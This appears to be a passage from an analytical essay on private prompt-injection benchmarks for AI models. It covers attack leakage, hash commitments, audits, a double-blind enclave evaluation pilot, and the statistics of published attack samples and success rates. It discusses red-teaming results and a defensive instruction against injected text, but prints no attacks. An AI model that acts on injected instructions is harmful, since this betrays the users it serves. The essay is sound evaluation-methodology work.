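Most outside testers have only what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access, meaning they send text to a model through an online interface and read the replies. Every private attack therefore reaches the servers of the company being tested, and a benchmark run like the one for Fable 5.1 sends each attack about four times.

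The company may log the text of the attacks for ordinary reasons such as billing or detecting abuse. Someone might then deliberately search the logs for test items. The attacks could also leak by accident, without anyone noticing, if engineers later use logged conversations as training data.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long relied on contracts and on agreements not to log test prompts. Contracts give a company a strong reason to behave well, but an outsider cannot check that it deleted every copy of the prompts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. An evaluator could keep its tests secret by running them on its own copy of the model, but developers almost never allow that.

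Attacks can also leak through people authorized to have them. Competition participants remember what they wrote and may use it again elsewhere. The keeper also has to trust each company that receives part of the set to prevent leaks by its staff and keep the attacks out of its training data.

Attacks lose their value even if they never leak. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's ART benchmark in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, after Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. ART came from a competition in March and April 2025, so it was useful to Anthropic for little more than a year. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much the high scores were due to better security and how much to familiarity with ART's attacks.

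### Fixing the test in advance

A keeper could quietly change a private suite after seeing the results, perhaps by dropping a scenario that a sponsor's model failed. A cryptographic hash function offers an easy way to rule this out. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

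Before testing, the keeper puts everything that affects the score into a file T, including the attacks, the scenarios, the judge and the number of runs. It then generates a long random number r and publishes

h = H(r ‖ T)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. The keeper runs the test and announces the scores. When it retires the suite, it publishes r and T, and anyone can recompute h and confirm that the file has not changed since the first announcement.

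The random number stops a company that has logged an attack from computing the attack's fingerprint and checking whether it matches a published one. This matters most when the keeper hashes each attack separately.

If the keeper hashes each attack separately, it can later reveal one without revealing the rest. It hashes each attack with its own random number, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating this until one hash is left. It publishes only that last hash. To prove later that a particular attack was in a set of 1,130, the keeper reveals the attack, its random number and at most 11 other hashes.

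Fingerprints would help readers follow a benchmark as it grows. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's set gained 670 attacks between July and September, but the two totals, 1,130 and 1,804, differ by 674. The discrepancy hardly matters and may be due to rounding, but Gray Swan could use fingerprints of both editions to show exactly which attacks it had kept, added or removed.

A dishonest keeper could still publish fingerprints for several suites and later reveal only the convenient one, so keepers should announce in advance which fingerprint belongs to which test. A fingerprint also cannot prove that the keeper ran the file it committed to, or that the test is any good.

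### Auditors and retired attacks

Someone has to read the attacks to judge whether a private benchmark is any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving outside auditors deep access to AI companies' confidential information, and its methods would also suit a private benchmark. Auditors could work in a clean room, an isolated environment that makes it hard to carry information out, and the benchmark's keeper could exclude anyone involved in decisions at a competing company.

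An auditor of an attack suite could check that the scenarios resemble real work, reread a sample of replies to see how often the judge was wrong, and rerun some attacks. Checking the records of who received which attacks, and when, would be just as important. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry ministry, recommends giving enough information for others to understand a result and use it responsibly. For an attack benchmark, an auditor's summary of those records would be more useful to readers than a more precise score.

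UK AISI and CAISI are natural candidates to do the checking because they already hold the full set of attacks from the earlier competition. But they also helped build the benchmark, so they would partly be checking their own work.

Payment for outside audits is harder to arrange. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he has suggested a fund that the whole industry pays into and a rule that companies may pay for their auditor but not choose it. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. From 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. Those audits will check compliance with that law and need not cover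 the benchmarks in developers' system cards.

A keeper that retires a suite can publish its attacks, which lets outsiders do some of the auditor's work. They could find duplicates, unrealistic scenarios and mistakes by the judge. This would check only an old score, but if a keeper's last three suites held up well, outsiders would have some reason to trust the fourth. The keeper has to include the attacks that failed, because publishing only the successes would hide how weak the rest of the test was. It would have to delay publishing any attacks that still work on current products.

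### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations reported a test in which Google could not read the questions and the evaluators could not copy the model. The others were AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors, says this was probably the first time the technology used in the test had protected both a leading company's private model and another organisation's private benchmark.

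An earlier trial in 2024 tested the idea without real secrets. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how staff from Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an open-source model, as a stand-in, with five rows from a public dataset as the test data.

#### How it works

The method relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts while programs are running, so the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the code in the enclave, which lets people elsewhere confirm which program is running before they send it anything.

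Enclaves normally protect one customer from the company that owns the computer, but here two parties needed protection from each other. According to MINT Research, they first had to agree on the code the enclave would run. This was awkward because Google did not want to reveal the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may not want to reveal the code that grades the answers.

The designers broke each program into small pieces and let the owner hide the sensitive ones. The hidden pieces may call only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can therefore approve code it cannot fully read, knowing the code has no way to send the prompts to Google.

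Once both sides had approved the code and checked the attestation, they sent the encrypted prompts and model weights into the enclave. The model answered the prompts there, and the results went only to the recipient both sides had agreed on. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then gave Google a confidential report.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that fitted on a single chip. AVERI used prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve for AILuminate, and the Singapore institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Nvidia, the chip's maker, measured a slowdown of less than 5% from encryption, but legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

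#### What the participants still had to trust

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, but the technical report is more cautious. MINT Research explains that some of Google's code remained closed to inspection because rewriting all of it to fit the scheme was too much work. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

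Google also ran the computer. Its own services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the two matched. The prompts were much safer than in an ordinary online test, but their protection depended partly on Google, the company that was not supposed to see them. An attestation service run by someone else would remove one of these weaknesses.

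Enclave software can also have ordinary bugs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits of a different enclave system, which Meta built to process private messages with AI. The firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run other code while the fingerprint still looked correct. Google's system may not have this flaw, but flaws like it are why someone needs to audit the enclave as well as the benchmark.

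Larger models will be harder to test this way because they run on many chips at once, and the designers name encrypted clusters of chips as their next goal. Agents will also be harder to test because an injection test needs a simulated inbox, browser or code editor. The simulation and any adaptive attacker would have to run inside the enclave with no internet connection. This seems possible in principle, but each side would have far more code to review.

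#### What the enclave cannot fix

An enclave protects prompts only while they are inside it. If an evaluator has already sent them through an ordinary interface, the company may have a copy, so choosing unused prompts from MLCommons's reserve was sensible. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark have already been sent to several companies' servers, so moving the benchmark into an enclave would mainly protect new attacks.

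The pilot also gave outsiders no score to trust, because the participants published their method but no safety results for Gemini. The participants also had existing ties to one another. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding, and thanks Brundage and William Isaac, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement, for supporting the software over the years. AVERI took no payment for the work.

Even a perfect enclave would only guarantee that the agreed test ran on the agreed model without leaking. If the prompts are too easy, the judge misreads the answers, or the scenarios look nothing like real work, the score will be as misleading as it would be without the enclave. For Claude Opus 5, an enclave could have shown that Anthropic did not learn the attacks during the test, but not whether Anthropic had trained on similar ones beforehand or how badly the model would do against a stronger attacker.

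## What a published sample tells about the unpublished suite

Some keepers publish part of a private suite. Gray Swan released 95 of the 2,679 attacks from its 2026 injection competition, and anyone can run them against a new filter. The result can safely be used to estimate how the filter would do on the other 2,584 only if the keeper drew the published attacks at random from the whole suite.

### Random samples and safe samples

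A random sample resembles the suite it came from, even in ways the keeper never thought to check, within a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. MLCommons wants this kind of resemblance between AILuminate's practice and official sets. A keeper who worries about misuse will instead pick attacks that are safe to publish, which are mostly attacks that work against few systems.

Suppose an invented suite has 1,000 attacks. Of these, 900 transfer between models and 100 do not, and the keeper publishes 50 of the 100. A new defence stops every attack that doesn't transfer but only 70% of those that do. Its attack success rate (ASR) on the published sample is 0%, and its ASR on the suite is

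(900 × 0.30 + 100 × 0) / 1,000 = 27%

If the keeper had drawn 50 attacks at random from all 1,000, about 13 or 14 would have succeeded. The estimated success rate would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but the chance of seeing no successes would have been less than one in a million. Publishing more of the safe attacks would not have helped, because even all 100 would have given a score of 0%.

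Jain and colleagues obtained a similar result with real models when they added a paragraph to the defending models' instructions, telling them to trust the main part of their input over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. It fell to zero in 90 battles in the two scenarios where attackers claimed false authority, over a conference paper and over prices in a game. It was still 39% in the other four, and the paragraph made no difference in the one involving another user's password. Someone who had seen only the two authority scenarios would have thought that the added paragraph stopped the attacks entirely.

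### What the 95 published attacks can show

If a defence blocks all 95 of Gray Swan's published attacks, the highest true success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/95) ≈ 3.1%

This bound covers only attacks that, like those in the sample, beat Qwen3 VL 235B and failed on every closed model when Gray Swan replayed them. The sample provides no bound for the rest of the suite. The bound also assumes that the 95 outcomes are independent.

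The replay shows how little the sample can reveal about the whole benchmark. Under Gray Swan's selection rule, every closed model scored 0% on these 95 attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues found very different rates there.

| Closed model | ASR on the 95 published attacks | ASR on all 2,679 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 45% |
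| Amazon's Nova 1 Premier | 0% | 51% |

A developer who tests a closed model on the public attacks learns almost nothing about whether it is closer to Claude Opus 4.5 or to Nova 1 Premier.

A random sample of 95 attacks would have been much more informative but also more dangerous. On average, it would have included one or two of the 44 attacks that first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and about five of the 150 that first succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks transfer best, so Gray Swan had good reason to leave them out, but leaving them out makes the sample useless for estimating the suite's score.

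#### The suite is also a selection

Even the full benchmark is not a random sample of the competition's successful attacks. The limit of nine for each combination of model and scenario kept 44 of the roughly 60 successes against Claude Opus 4.5, but at most 369 of the roughly 1,700 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The limit is a sensible way to get variety, but it also means that a score on the suite depends on how many attacks against each model it includes.

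An attack suite's success rate can depend heavily on which models its attacks originally beat. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 previously successful input sequences, which succeeded in 10.8% of trials against Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 62, 38 had originally beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 12 had beaten Opus. The rate rises to 16.6% if each original target's sequences get equal weight, and falls to 2.7% if the sequences that first beat Opus are left out. All three figures are correct, so a reader who doesn't know which one a keeper has used could be wrong by a factor of six.

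### Attacks that succeed and fail together

A suite can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. Gray Swan's 2,679 attacks fall into 41 scenarios, an average of about 65 each. If a model is unusually resistant to attacks in one scenario, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar tasks, most of the attacks there will fail, and the later failures will add little information to the first few.

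Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the number in each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same scenario. It is 0 if attacks in one scenario are no more likely to share an outcome than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With an assumed ρ of 0.2,

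2,679 / (1 + 64.3 × 0.2) ≈ 190

For a model with an ASR of 45%, the margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to about 7.

Doubling the number of attacks on the same scenarios to about 5,400 would raise the effective size only to about 200, while spreading the original 2,679 attacks over twice as many scenarios would raise it to about 365. A keeper with a limited budget should usually pay for new scenarios before more attacks on the old ones.

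The correction matters for predicting how a model will do in new situations. A reader who cares only about these 41 scenarios can be more confident. Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 4.82% for scenarios with tools such as email or shopping, with a 95% range of 4.68% to 4.96%. That range implies around 90,000 independent attempts, and it reasonably describes what happened in the competition. But there were only 18 such scenarios, and with a correlation of 0.2, no number of attempts on them could give more information than 18 / 0.2 = 90 independent attempts. For new scenarios of the same sort, the margin would be more than 4 percentage points either way.

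Correlation also reduces the information in the 95 public attacks. If they came from 19 scenarios with five in each, a correlation of 0.2 within scenarios would make them equivalent to about 53 independent attacks, and the upper bound would rise from 3.1% to about 5.5%. Shared templates reduce the information further, which the formula does not account for. One template worked in 21 scenarios, so a model that learns to resist it will improve in all of them.

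#### Measuring the correlation

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but published results can show whether it is reasonable. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a test of browser agents with 389 scenarios and ten attack strings for each. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table compares the second figure with the share expected if attempts were independent, for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

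| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 90% | 54.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 48% | 18.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.9% | 2.06% |

Successes against the two older models were heavily concentrated. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for clustered results, fits these figures with a correlation of about 0.4 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.45 for Opus 4.5. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in only about eight scenarios, too few for a useful estimate. The calculation is approximate because Anthropic counts only the injections that a model saw. Still, a correlation of 0.2 doesn't look too high. At 0.45, Gray Swan's 2,679 attacks would provide about as much information as 90 independent ones.

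### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Clustering also explains figures that Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the values from Anthropic's chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The third column of the table applies the formula for repeated independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

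| Model (with thinking) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, if independent | 10 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time against every model in the table, but the measured rate for Opus 4.5 was 63.0%. A simple mixture in which 37% of scenarios never break and the other 63% break on 7.5% of attempts comes very close to all three of its figures. The mixture gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Real scenarios surely vary more than this, and some that didn't break in 100 attempts might break in the next 100.

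#### Which test the figures come from

In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributes these results to the older Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, not to the 2026 competition, which also included the model. Gray Swan chose a subset of ART attacks that had worked on several models, so this sample errs in the opposite direction from the 95 public attacks, making models look weaker than an ordinary selection of attacks would.

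The card has two ART charts, but its text doesn't give the numbers. One chart covers only indirect prompt injections, and the other adds jailbreaks and direct injections by the user. In the later card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% for 100 attempts, using only indirect injections in 19 scenarios, so the 63.0% is probably from the combined test. Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected some grading errors between the two cards, which may account for part of the gap.

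The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* presents 63% as the success rate of prompt injection after 100 attempts. A company worried about malicious emails could mistake that for its own risk, but the figure closer to its situation is about a quarter as large.

Opus 4.5 is no longer current. In the comparison that Schneier reposted, attackers on Gray Swan's later benchmark beat Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time when given 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 3%, so successes may still be somewhat clustered, though rounding makes the size of the gap uncertain.

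### Why a few scenarios cannot rank systems

A keeper might publish a few complete scenarios as examples. The ART paper publishes five. Readers can learn a lot about the style of the test from such examples, but should not use them to compare models, because models often have different weak points.

Jain and colleagues measured this in their benchmark of live attackers, using Kendall's W. Each of the 21 scenarios ranks the three defending models by how often attackers beat them. Without ties,

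W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where m is the number of scenarios, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if every scenario produces the same order and 0 if the models' total ranks are equal. In the abstract for the conference ICML, Jain and colleagues give a W of 0.21. The current version of the paper has slightly different success rates and corrects for ties, and its W is 0.13. Random rankings would average about 0.05, so the agreement is weak on either figure.

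Over all 21 scenarios, attackers had the least success against Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.4, then Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only one scenario puts the three models in that order without a tie. If a keeper published three scenarios chosen at random, the counts for each scenario imply that Gemini would do worse than Opus in 76% of possible samples, better in 14% and equally well in 10%. Opus and GPT-5.4 are much closer, and Opus would be ahead in only 53% of samples. A keeper who picked scenarios for safety or clarity could end up with a less representative sample than a random one.

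Some of the disagreement is noise, since each model faced only 15 battles per scenario and many differences amount to a single battle. But the larger follow-up tests confirmed that Opus was much weaker in the password scenario and Gemini was much weaker in the conference scenario. A sample with only the password scenario would make Gemini look far safer than Opus, and a sample with only the conference scenario would do the opposite.

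The type of agent in the sample matters too. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, most models were easiest to attack when they used tools such as email, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were easiest to attack when they operated a computer through the screen. Claude's ASR was 1.1% on screen tasks and 0.6% with tools, while Gemini's was 16.2% and 8.9%. A sample without screen tasks would leave out the worst results for both models.

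Differences between versions of one system may be easier to see. In a competition organised by Jain and colleagues, teams built their own defences around the same open model. The scenarios ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty for the organisers' basic defence as they did, on average, for the other 20 defences (a rank correlation of 0.95). A developer could therefore learn something about a small change to its own product from scenarios that would be a poor basis for comparing that product with a competitor's.

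### What a keeper can publish without revealing attacks

Most of the information an outsider needs to interpret a sample is harmless to publish. The keeper can start by disclosing the sampling rule, including how many attacks qualified and how many it published. Gray Swan disclosed the criterion it used to choose its 95 attacks, so outsiders can see that they are unrepresentative. If a keeper also reports how many attacks of each kind the suite contains, readers can reweight the results, provided the sample has at least some of each. In the invented suite, a few randomly chosen transferable attacks would have shown that the true ASR was well above zero.

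Scores for each scenario would be even more useful. The keeper can identify the scenarios by number if their descriptions are sensitive. Readers could then calculate the clustering themselves and check whether a lead depends on one or two scenarios.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on ART, extended thinking raised the model's ASR at 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%, although it had made earlier models safer. Anthropic could not investigate properly because Gray Swan had withheld the scenarios and the model's responses. ART has 19 scenarios, so the increase is equivalent to little more than one of them. Per-scenario scores would have shown whether one scenario caused the change or the model had become slightly weaker in many.

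Developers rarely publish that much. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent use, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks. Google published no injection results.

The keeper should also give the dates of the attacks, the sample's release and any change to the grading. A reader can then judge whether a developer could have tuned a defence to the sample, and whether two scores come from the same version of the test. The Opus 4.6 card, for instance, includes a note about corrected grading. Without it, someone comparing that card with the older one might mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

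Finally, the keeper can run many systems on both the sample and the full suite and publish the correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation would suggest that the sample at least ranks systems in roughly the right order. The correlation is undefined for the closed models in Gray Swan's replay because they all scored zero on the 95 public attacks. A correlation from a few systems is also imprecise. With 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.94.

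Each system's scores on the sample and the suite are more useful than the correlation alone, because a sample can rank systems perfectly and still make all of them look too safe. For example, the correlation is 1 if systems that score 2%, 4% and 6% on the sample score 20%, 40% and 60% on the suite. The suite's keeper would also need to repeat the comparison with systems built after the sample's release, because developers may have tuned those systems to the public attacks.
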